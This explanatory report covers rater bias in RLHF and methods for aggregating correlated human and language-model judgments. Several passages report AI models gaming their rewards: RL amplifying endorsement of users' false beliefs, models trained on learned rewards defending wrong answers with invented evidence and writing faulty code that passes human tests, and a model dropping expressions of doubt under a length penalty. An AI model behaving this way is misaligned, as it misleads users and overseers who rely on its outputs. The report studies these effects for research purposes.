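Training breaks the pattern because quality is harder to increase than the lean. A language model can write longer answers or sound more certain whenever that raises its score, but it can't state facts it hasn't learned. Once quality stops improving, any further rise in the score must come from the lean.

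Even a small lean can then have a large effect. In the usual idealization of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each response by

e^(w × score)

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number w measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that endorses the belief to one that corrects it. If the answers otherwise score the same, the endorsing ones lead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Each unit of w then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5. The model endorses the belief 39% of the time at w = 1, 76% at w = 5 and 96% at w = 10. A 60–40 split among raters has become near-unanimity in the model.

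Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training makes a behavior more common if and only if the behavior correlates positively, among the original model's responses, with the exponential weight above. Under weak pressure, endorsement therefore becomes more common only if endorsing answers have a higher average score than the others.

Their result also shows why counting raters' choices isn't enough to tell which kind of answer scores higher on average. Average scores depend on the log-odds of each choice, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If 60% of raters prefer endorsement in each of nine pairs, but 99% prefer correction in a tenth, the correcting answers score slightly higher on average.

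To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring answer from a set of candidates, larger sets made endorsement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

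### When training made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how optimization affects people. The two tasks had known answers, so the result can't be a matter of taste. In one, a language model answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choices. In the other, it wrote short programs.

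The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters and compared their outputs before and after reinforcement learning. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

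| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers, with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote.

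Adding judges could make this worse. If all wrong answers were equally convincing, a panel of 11 would have approved 27% of them before training with the first reward model and 85% afterward. The model had barely improved, but a developer who relied on the panel would conclude that it had improved a lot.

The reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to be responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The judges spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models', so they weren't trying less hard either. But they worked under time limits and might have caught more of the errors with more time. The models were also small and are now old.

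Training against a learned reward doesn't always have this effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a three-billion-parameter model trained against a more recent reward model kept the same accuracy on factual questions and the same stated confidence. Problems began when the researchers tried to correct a bias.

### Adjusting for a feature someone has named

The main remedy is to give the suspected feature its own term. LMSYS did this for its chatbot ranking by fitting

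σ(s₁ − s₂ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …),

where s₁ and s₂ are the chatbots' scores, each z is a difference in style, such as relative length, and each γ is the weight that voters give it. The adjusted ranking uses only the chatbots' scores. When LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

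*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) introduces FactorBT, a model that treats a rater's bias as an occasional lapse. The rater judges by quality with some probability, and otherwise responds only to irrelevant features, such as which option is on the left of the screen. For each rater, the model estimates this probability and the response to each feature.

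FactorBT gave the most accurate ranking of the methods tested on a set of text passages that people had compared for reading difficulty. It stayed accurate when the researchers added simulated raters who always chose the first passage. It did less well in a comparison of search engines where some simulated raters always chose the left-hand page and others always chose one company's page. Crowd-BT was more stable there, although it doesn't model such biases.

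Position on the screen is an easy case because it has nothing to do with quality, whereas length is often related to it. For example, LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Arena, the ranking's current operator, gives a similar warning about positive tone.

The labels can't show how much of length's effect on raters comes from longer answers being better and how much is rater error. In each of the three hypothetical datasets below, an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.5 points to the score that raters act on. The rest of the quality gap is independent of length and has a spread of one point. The labels therefore have the same distribution in all three datasets.

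| Real benefit of length | Raters' lean toward length | Wrong if the developer keeps the length term | Wrong if the developer removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 14.8% of items | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 14.8% |

Removing the length term fully corrects the error if length has no value. If raters were right to value length, removing the term does exactly as much harm as keeping it would have done if length were worthless. If length deserves some weight but less than raters gave it, either choice can be a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing the effect of length, acknowledges that zero correlation with length may be the wrong target, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

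A developer who knows which rater supplied each label can learn which raters lean further than others toward a group of options, but not how far they all lean together. Shejole and colleagues describe a model called BARP, which gives each rater their own lean. If the groups are long and short responses, the developer could add one point to the score of every long response and subtract one point from every rater's lean toward long responses, and all the predicted choices would stay the same.

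Developers can also change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature, such as extra jargon, and trained the reward models further. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had favored lists no more than people did and flattery less than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

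Some newer reward models may also have overcorrected for the bias toward long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and long answers to school math problems while holding correctness fixed. An older reward model favored the longer answers, but some of the best current ones penalized them.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction for agreement. It lowers the scores of answers that endorse a false belief just enough that training doesn't make those answers more common. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41 points, and the model would continue to endorse the false belief 30% of the time. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and answers that endorse them, and a language model might learn to endorse a belief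 in ways the detector misses.

A correction that reduces one bias can strengthen another that nobody has identified. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the drop. One plausible explanation is that the model shortened its responses by leaving out expressions of doubt.

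Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses may not show whether the correction worked or only moved the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish the two, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. Whether the correction works also depends on which language model the developer then trains, because different models produce different responses.

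A review of 30 published methods for correcting leans found that none reported enough to rule out a shift onto another feature. It recommends optimizing at least two language models against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness along with length, confidence and agreement with the user. This would catch a shift onto any of those features, but not onto one the developer didn't think to measure.

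## When raters' errors are correlated in a Dawid-Skene model

A reward model learns a bias that its raters share. A Dawid-Skene model, which uses a record of who gave each label to reduce the weight of unreliable raters, may not correct this. It estimates each rater's reliability from how often they agree with the others, and raters with the same bias agree with each other more than careful raters do. The model can therefore give the biased raters the most weight.

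### How agreement passes for competence

Suppose five raters judge the same large set of comparisons. Three of them always choose the longer response, which is better in 60% of the comparisons. The other two read carefully and are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent of length and of each other.

The three length raters form a majority on every item, so the EM algorithm starts by treating the longer response as always correct. It then estimates those three raters' competence at 100%. The careful raters chose the longer response on 57% of items (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), so the model estimates their competence at 57%. The next round marks every longer response as certainly right, and the estimates stop changing. The model's answers are right 60% of the time, whereas either careful rater alone would have been right 85% of the time.

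A better starting point or more data wouldn't help. Three independent raters with 60% competence would all agree on only 28% of items, but these three agree on every item, so the true competences explain the votes badly. On average, an item's votes are about 3.3 times as likely under the wrong solution as under the true competences.

The agreement rates show that some errors are correlated. If all errors were independent, the earlier calculation from three raters' agreement rates would give a rater the same estimate in every trio, but the estimates here differ. For two length raters and one careful rater, the calculation gives 100%, 100% and 57%. For one length rater and both careful raters, it gives 60%, 85% and 85%, which is correct.

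The votes don't show which raters share a bias. They would look the same if the longer response were always better and the two "careful" raters shared some other bias. A developer who knew that the other three raters were all choosing the longer response could count them as a single weak rater, follow the careful raters when they agree, and use length to break ties. This method would be right 88% of the time, but the developer couldn't justify it from the votes alone.

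Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the error that comes from treating repeated ratings from a single language model as independent. Seven open-weight models each judged, ten times per item, whether responses to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. The researchers then fitted a model in the Dawid-Skene tradition, which treated the ten ratings as independent once the correct answer is fixed, and compared its estimates with error rates computed from human labels.

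The fit underestimated the total error rate (wrong acceptances plus wrong rejections) in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, by a median of 31 percentage points. A language model that gives the same wrong answer ten times looks like ten raters agreeing, so the fit puts both error rates close to zero. In a simulation with true error rates of 15% and 10% and a correlation of 0.9 between ratings, the estimates added up to about 3% instead of 25%. Increasing the number of ratings from three to twenty made almost no difference.

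Zhang and Martinez's remedy adds one parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. They prove that with at least five ratings per item, the votes determine this parameter and the error rates in almost every case, provided the language model accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the new model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value from human labels about 90% of the time. But the verdicts on individual items hardly improved. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.75, the new model was right on 86.8% of items, compared with 86.7% for a majority of ten ratings and 86.2% for a single rating.

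### Kish's formula

How many independent votes is a correlated panel worth? Let v be the variance of one rater's errors, coded as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The share of a panel of k raters who are wrong then has variance

(v/k) · (1 + (k − 1)r).

With n independent raters, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

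n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for survey samples, in which neighbors tend to give similar answers. As k grows, n approaches an upper limit of 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 9 raters | 101 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

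By this measure, Zhang and Martinez's ten repeated ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on the balanced half of the benchmark.

The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item, which is only loosely related to how often the majority is right. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half the items and 65% on the other half, and err independently within each item. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.14, which caps the effective number of votes at about seven. The majority of seven independent raters who are each right 80% of the time would be right 97% of the time, but the majority of a large enough panel would be right on every item in this example, because no item misleads most raters. A low effective number is therefore a reason to check a panel's accuracy, but it can't replace that check.

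### Nine language models worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made both measurements for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The 1,000 items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled each item, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

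The nine models were each wrong on 28–36% of items. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Groups of five models averaged 1.96 independent votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. To estimate how independent judges would have done, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them and estimated each model's confusion matrix within each group. He then simulated panels by drawing each model's vote separately from those matrices and taking the majority. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real panel.

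All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, or about one in eleven. If the models' errors had been independent, about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong.

Kohli tried to make the models less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers all left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were together worth 1.93 votes. All nine models are older than today's best ones, which may be more or less correlated.

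Kohli then tested whether better weights could recover the lost accuracy. The table includes MNLI (the dataset described above), two more ChaosNLI datasets, and the preference comparisons from RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene model | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
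| Weights based on known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on known accuracy and correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The Dawid-Skene model and the accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the simple majority and the prediction. The Dawid-Skene model reached that 11% on AlphaNLI but did worse than the simple majority on MNLI. Weights that took correlation into account closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost accuracy on AlphaNLI. On three of the four datasets, a developer would have done better using the best single model, but identifying that model requires reference labels.

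Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of such a panel. That may be true of these nine models, whose errors were all positively correlated, but it doesn't follow from the effective number of votes. The five raters in the earlier example have an average correlation of 0.3 and are worth 2.3 votes by Kish's formula, about the same as Kohli's panel, but the right weights raise their accuracy from 60% to 88% because the correlation is confined to three of them.

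### People on the same items

For comparison, Kohli reports that human panels were worth 5.79 votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from that item's pool of human labels and treated them as the votes of ten interchangeable people, rather than having the same ten people judge every item.

The comparison favors people because human labels also define the correct answer. On a two-choice item, no more than half of the people can be wrong, but all nine models can be. If most people share a misconception, it becomes the correct answer, and models that avoid it appear to share an error. So we can't conclude from these figures that people's mistakes are more independent than the models'.

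A benchmark like this measures how well a panel of models predicts a large human panel's answers, but not whether those answers are right. People were also divided on some of the items the models got wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these no answer got half the human votes. On average, 35% of people chose the same wrong answer as the models.

But ambiguity doesn't account for all of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Of the four datasets, the effective number of votes was lowest on RewardBench, which doesn't take its reference labels from a vote of 100 people.

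### Ising models

Several recent methods drop the assumption of independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighboring atoms tend to line up. Code a vote for the first response as J = 1 and a vote for the second as J = 0. Given the correct answer, the log-probability of a set of votes is, apart from a constant,

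Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

Each h describes one judge's tendency to choose the first response. Each W describes a pair of judges and is positive if they tend to choose the first response together. Setting every W to zero gives the Dawid-Skene model.

If the W values are the same whichever response is better, the most accurate rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for redundancy. If they differ, agreement between two judges is evidence about which response is better, and no weighted vote can fully use that evidence.

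Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule that assumes independence can keep a constant error rate however many judges there are, even if every judge is better than chance. An example with a very large panel shows how:

- When the first response is better, the judges move as a group. On 90% of these items, nine tenths of them vote for the first response. On the other 10%, nine tenths vote for the second.
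- When the second response is better, the judges don't move as a group, and 60% of them vote for it.

Each judge is right 82% of the time on the first kind of item and 60% on the second. When nine tenths of a large panel chooses the second response, a rule that assumes independence gives a probability of essentially 1 that the second response is better. The rule is wrong in all of these cases, which make up 5% of all items if the two kinds are equally common. A rule that allows for dependence can be right in all of them, because only the first kind of item produces such lopsided votes.

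That better rule would have to take an overwhelming vote for the second response as proof that the first is better. The theorem shows what can go wrong in principle, but real judges may never behave this way.

In a second example, with only three judges, one pattern of votes leaves the first response with a 4% chance of being better. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence puts that chance at 97%. But this pattern appears on only about one item in 400, and over all patterns the rule that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best possible rule.

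The gains on real data were larger. Six language models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate. The researchers fitted each statistical model to between 1,000 and 3,000 items without using the correct answers.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
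| Ising model, same W for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate W for each answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These results are more encouraging than Kohli's, but the judges and tasks were different, and the table has no row for the best single judge. The toxicity labels come from majority votes by people, so the toxicity column measures agreement with people.

The method relies on the assumption that all dependence is between pairs of judges, which keeps the number of unknowns manageable. Six judges can produce 64 patterns of votes, which gives 63 independent frequencies, and the version with separate W values has 43 unknowns. With four judges, it would have 21 unknowns and only 15 frequencies, so the votes couldn't determine them.

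Even enough frequencies don't guarantee the right answer. In the five-rater example, an Ising model fits the votes equally well whether the careful raters or the length raters are following the truth. Balasubramanian and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer already has the correct parameters, and they leave open whether fitting the model to votes gives the correct rule.

### Separating quality from confounders

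An Ising model describes which judges agree with each other, but not why. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model the reasons in *CARE* (confounder-aware aggregation for reliable evaluation). They treat each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and *confounders*, which are hidden factors that several judges react to, such as length or writing style.

The method starts from the pattern of dependence between judges' scores. An earlier version of the paper, *From Many Voices to One*, describes splitting this pattern into two parts. The *sparse* part covers direct links between a few pairs of judges, and the *low-rank* part covers a few hidden factors that each affect many judges. A second step then separates quality from the other hidden factors.

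Zhao and colleagues prove that the method can recover this structure under shared confounders, but only if the real dependence takes the assumed form. The developer also needs a reason to treat one factor as quality. In the five-rater example, the votes reflect two factors, truth and length, and the developer can't tell from the votes alone which is which. The developer could compare each factor with measurable properties of the responses, as Zhao and colleagues do for length, style and readability. A factor that closely tracks word count is probably a confounder, unless longer answers are better.

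Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks. This reduction is relative, so in the best case an error rate of 20% would fall to 14.6%. Kohli expects methods like CARE to face the same limits as other weighting schemes but didn't test any such methods.

### Deciding when to stop asking

The methods so far combine a fixed set of votes. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a developer who collects judgments one at a time and must decide when to stop. The developer starts with a label for a comparison and can accept it, ask another judge to inspect it, get a new label, send the comparison to a more reliable arbiter, or leave it unresolved.

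JABER tracks the joint probability of two unknowns, whether the current label is correct and whether a shared bias is active. Suppose inspectors approve a correct label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the wrong label favors the longer response and the inspectors share a bias toward length, they might approve it 80% of the time too. Unbiased inspectors judging a correct label and biased inspectors judging a wrong one would then have the same approval rate.

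More inspections can't separate these two explanations. If the label starts with a 70% chance of being correct and the bias with a 30% chance of being active, many inspections with 80% approval bring the first figure to 84%, where it stays:

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84.

A model that ignores the bias would move toward 100% confidence. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model becomes certain of a wrong label whenever the bias makes inspectors more likely than not to approve that label.

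Some real judgments behave much like this. On an adversarial set of comparisons from the LLMBar benchmark, later judgments supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so their support was almost no evidence that the choice was correct.

JABER needs more outside information than the other methods. The developer has to know which response a bias would favor and have estimates of how strong the bias is and how reliable each kind of judgment is. The method also assumes that the bias doesn't switch on or off while the developer is working on an item.

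JABER's measured gains were modest. Yang and colleagues scored each method by a single loss that combined penalties for judgments used, errors and unresolved items. In simulations based on JABER's own assumptions, its loss was 4.65% lower on average than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. JABER's advantage over a method that ignored bias was clearer when errors were penalized heavily. In one such setting, JABER accepted wrong labels on 4.5% of items, compared with 15.2% for the method that ignored bias.

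In a test with real language models on only 40 factual claims, JABER made no errors and the method that ignored bias made one, a difference too small to mean much. JABER's cost advantage also depended on the penalties for errors and unresolved items. With lower penalties, it cost 19% more than the version with separate probabilities.

### Small evaluation sets

Models of dependence have many parameters, and developers often have few items to fit them to. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared several methods on full evaluation sets and on random subsets of 50 items. Five language models rated summaries and chatbot replies, and each method combined their ratings without human labels. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

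| | 1,600 summaries | 50 summaries | 360 replies | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Dawid-Skene model | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| CARE | 0.544 | 0.534 | 0.688 | 0.662 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

On the full sets, CARE did better than a plain average but not as well as a Dawid-Skene model, which assumes independence. On 50 items, CARE lost most of its advantage over the average for summaries and did slightly worse than the average for replies. On a third dataset, of 19,725 translated segments, all the methods were within about 0.01 of the average at both sizes.

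The Dawid-Skene model also lost most of its advantage on small sets. With ratings from 1 to 5, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, or 125 for the panel. In Ahn's summary data, 25% of these cells had fewer than five observations in the full set, and 86% did with 50 items. AGORA, Ahn's method, describes each judge with only five numbers on this scale. One measures how closely the judge's ratings follow quality, and the others are the judge's cutoffs between adjacent ratings. AGORA also assumes that judges' ratings are independent given quality, so its lead on small sets comes from needing less data, not from handling correlation better.

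The shortage is less severe for preference comparisons, where a confusion matrix has only four cells. But an Ising model adds a parameter for every pair of judges, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that their models reliably beat the independent rule only with enough items and judges.

### When correlation does no lasting harm

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large crowd with correlated errors still converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between its members' votes shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. Covariance here measures how much two people's votes move together once the correct answer is fixed. The theorem covers many voting rules, and a special case for majority voting goes back to Krishna Ladha in 1992.

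The theorem also needs Pivato's Identification condition. In a two-way vote, this holds if each voter's chance of being right exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin, whichever answer is correct. The expected share of correct votes then exceeds one half by at least that margin. The variance of the actual share is the average covariance over all pairs of voters, including each voter paired with themselves. If this variance shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows, the actual share settles near the expected one and the majority is almost certainly right.

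The number of independent votes a crowd is equivalent to can grow without limit even when some people influence each other strongly. Suppose each person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of 50 acquaintances and none with anyone else's. By Kish's formula, a crowd of n people is then equivalent to about n/26 independent votes, so 10,000 people are equivalent to about 385. Pivato proves similar results for social networks that aren't too densely connected and for groups that deliberate without any member becoming too influential.

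The condition fails when one cause affects everybody. If all raters lean toward longer responses, and this gives any two raters' errors a correlation of 0.1, the average covariance is about the same with ten raters as with ten million. Pivato cites a 2004 result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List for the case in which all voters rely on a few unreliable sources of information. However many people vote, the group can't be more reliable than those sources.

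Annotators who talk with a few coworkers are closer to Pivato's favorable case, but annotators who all follow the same flawed instructions fit the case Dietrich and List describe. Language models trained on much of the same text probably fit it too, and Kohli's results suggest that choosing models from different companies does little to change that.

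## What repeated labels and reference labels can settle

A developer can't always tell from votes alone which raters share a bias, or whether an unusual item misled the raters or the model. One who can afford more data can buy labels for new items, repeat labels for old ones, or *reference labels*, which are answers from a source more trustworthy than the raters. Prices vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, estimates that its annotators' labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, compared with roughly $5 to $22 for the long research reports mentioned earlier.

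### Every label or the majority vote

A developer with several labels per item can train on all of them or only on each item's majority vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares the two. In its theory, m raters label each of n items, and each rater's choice depends on a weighted sum of the item's features. This covers preference comparisons if the features are differences between the two responses. On every item, raters are more likely to choose the better response than the worse one, so all errors are idiosyncratic.

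The table shows the variance in the direction of the estimated weights, and this direction determines how the model ranks responses. The model is "correct" if it uses the right curve to turn a score difference into a probability. For instance, a logistic curve would be wrong for Crowd-BT's inattentive raters. The table ignores constant factors and assumes normally distributed features and many labels per item.

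| Model | Trained on | Variance with n items | Variance with N labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every label | 1/(nm) | 1/N |
| Correct | Majority votes | 1/(n√m) | √m/N |
| Wrong | Every label | 1/n | m/N |
| Wrong | Majority votes | 1/(n√m) | √m/N |

With a correct model, training on every label gives the usual benefit of averaging independent votes. Training only on the majority vote discards much of the information in the labels. With 100 labels per item, the majority is nearly certain unless the vote share is between about 40% and 60%, so only items in that range help locate the boundary between wins and losses. With m labels per item, these items make up a fraction of about 1/√m of the dataset.

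A wrong model loses the first advantage because its fit depends on which items are in the dataset. Suppose the developer has enough labels to know every item's vote share exactly. A correct model can match all of these shares for any set of items, but a model with the wrong curve can't, so its best fit is a compromise that varies with the set of items. More labels on the same items don't reduce this variation. Majority votes avoid the problem because they record only whether each vote share is above or below one half, which the wrong curve doesn't change.

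The effect of majority voting also depends on how difficult the items are. When most items are close to 50–50, majority votes are nearly as informative as the full set of labels. When most are easy, majority voting can remove almost all the noise, which makes the fit unstable because ever larger scores keep reducing the loss.

Training on majority votes also makes a model overconfident about individual raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer a response, the majority of nine raters will prefer it 73% of the time, and a model trained on such majorities learns the higher figure. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the scores grow in proportion to √m, where m is the number of raters per item. The ranking of responses stays the same, and a developer could compensate in reinforcement learning by pushing less hard toward high scores. But they prove that a developer can't determine the right scale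 from majority votes without knowing both m and the raters' curve. Publishing only the final verdict in a dataset therefore discards information that later users can't recover.

The experiments mostly favored keeping every label. In one, 39 crowdworkers had labeled each of 108 photographs as one of two similar species of blue bird. Models trained on all the labels predicted the workers' choices more accurately, and with better-calibrated probabilities, than models trained on majority votes. The test didn't check whether the workers had identified the birds correctly. In another dataset, with about 50 labels per photograph, more than 80% of the photographs had unanimous labels, and the two methods did about equally well. But training on every label did better on the 441 photographs where at most 90% of people agreed.

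A third test used simulated raters whose choices followed the model exactly. Training on every label was again best, followed by training on the probabilities from a Dawid-Skene model. Replacing those probabilities with the single most likely answer worsened the results. Majority votes never won because of a wrong model in any of these tests, so we can't tell from them how often that happens in practice. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a developer can regain the 1/m rate by estimating the raters' curve, or each rater's expertise, and then refitting the model to all the labels.

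### New items or repeat labels

The last column of the table assumes a fixed budget of N labels. None of its entries fall as m rises, so in this theory it is never better to buy a second label for an item than to label a new one. This matches Khetan and colleagues' result for raters above their 82.5% threshold. Both results assume that new items cost nothing beyond their labels.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found something similar in three datasets of emotions in conversation. The first additional vote on an item improved predictions of the panel's labels, but the second improved them only 32–38% as much. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

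Adding new items helps little if their labels are bad enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model. By contrast, a model with eight billion parameters trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. Curation combined human checks with automatic filtering, so the comparison doesn't show how much repeat labels alone would have helped.

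The best split can be quite different when a developer is evaluating models instead of training one. In an evaluation, no reward model pools the labels, so the estimate of how people feel about an item depends on that item's own votes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated tests of two AI systems by resampling real human ratings. One system answered like the human raters, and the other did the same but with random changes to 30% of its answers. The table shows the smallest budget at which the tests could reliably distinguish the two systems, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

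| Dataset | Scoring by majority verdict | Scoring by the full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 5,000 labels, 40 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 100 raters per item |
| D3code (offensive text) | 10,000 labels, 100 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 100 raters per item |
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 20 raters per item |

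Many raters per item are useful when the score depends on how raters' answers vary. But 1,000 labels with 100 raters per item cover only ten items. That was enough here because the worse system's errors were spread at random. A real system might fail only on medical questions, and a ten-item test could easily include none.

Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring raters' identities makes results look more certain than they are, because one rater's habits affect many items. For the Toxicity dataset, treating each item's raters as unrelated to the raters of other items reduced the number of labels that majority scoring appeared to need from 2,500 to 500.

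### What a second label reveals

Even if repeat labels are a poor way to train a model, a small number can show what kind of errors the raters make. Take the earlier example in which 68% of labels agree with the answer that the features favor. If every item has the same 68% vote share, two independently drawn raters will agree on

0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5%

of items. If each item instead splits 80 to 20, with the majority going against the features on a fifth of items, two raters will agree on

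0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

Two labels on each of a few hundred items would therefore clearly distinguish the two cases. The difference is 11.5 percentage points, and with 300 items the standard error is less than three.

In general, if q is the average vote share, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)² + 2 × (variance of the vote share between items).

Agreement above the level expected from q alone therefore measures how much items with the same features differ. Few real items have identical features, but a developer can use a reward model's predictions instead. For each held-out item with predicted vote share p, the expected agreement between two raters is p² + (1 − p)². If raters agree more often than the average expected agreement, they are responding to something the model has missed. The predictions have to be calibrated, because overconfident ones would make the expected agreement too high and could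 hide the effect. The two raters also mustn't influence each other.

Two labels per item can show how much vote shares vary but not how many majorities are reversed. Suppose half the items have a vote share of 92% and the other half 44%. The average is again 68%, and two raters again agree on 68% of items, but now half the majorities go against the features instead of a fifth. A third label begins to separate these cases. All three raters would choose the favored answer on 43.2% of items, compared with 41.1% if every item split 80 to 20. The developer would need about 5,000 items with three labels each to detect this difference with confidence.

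### Three labels and an item's error rates

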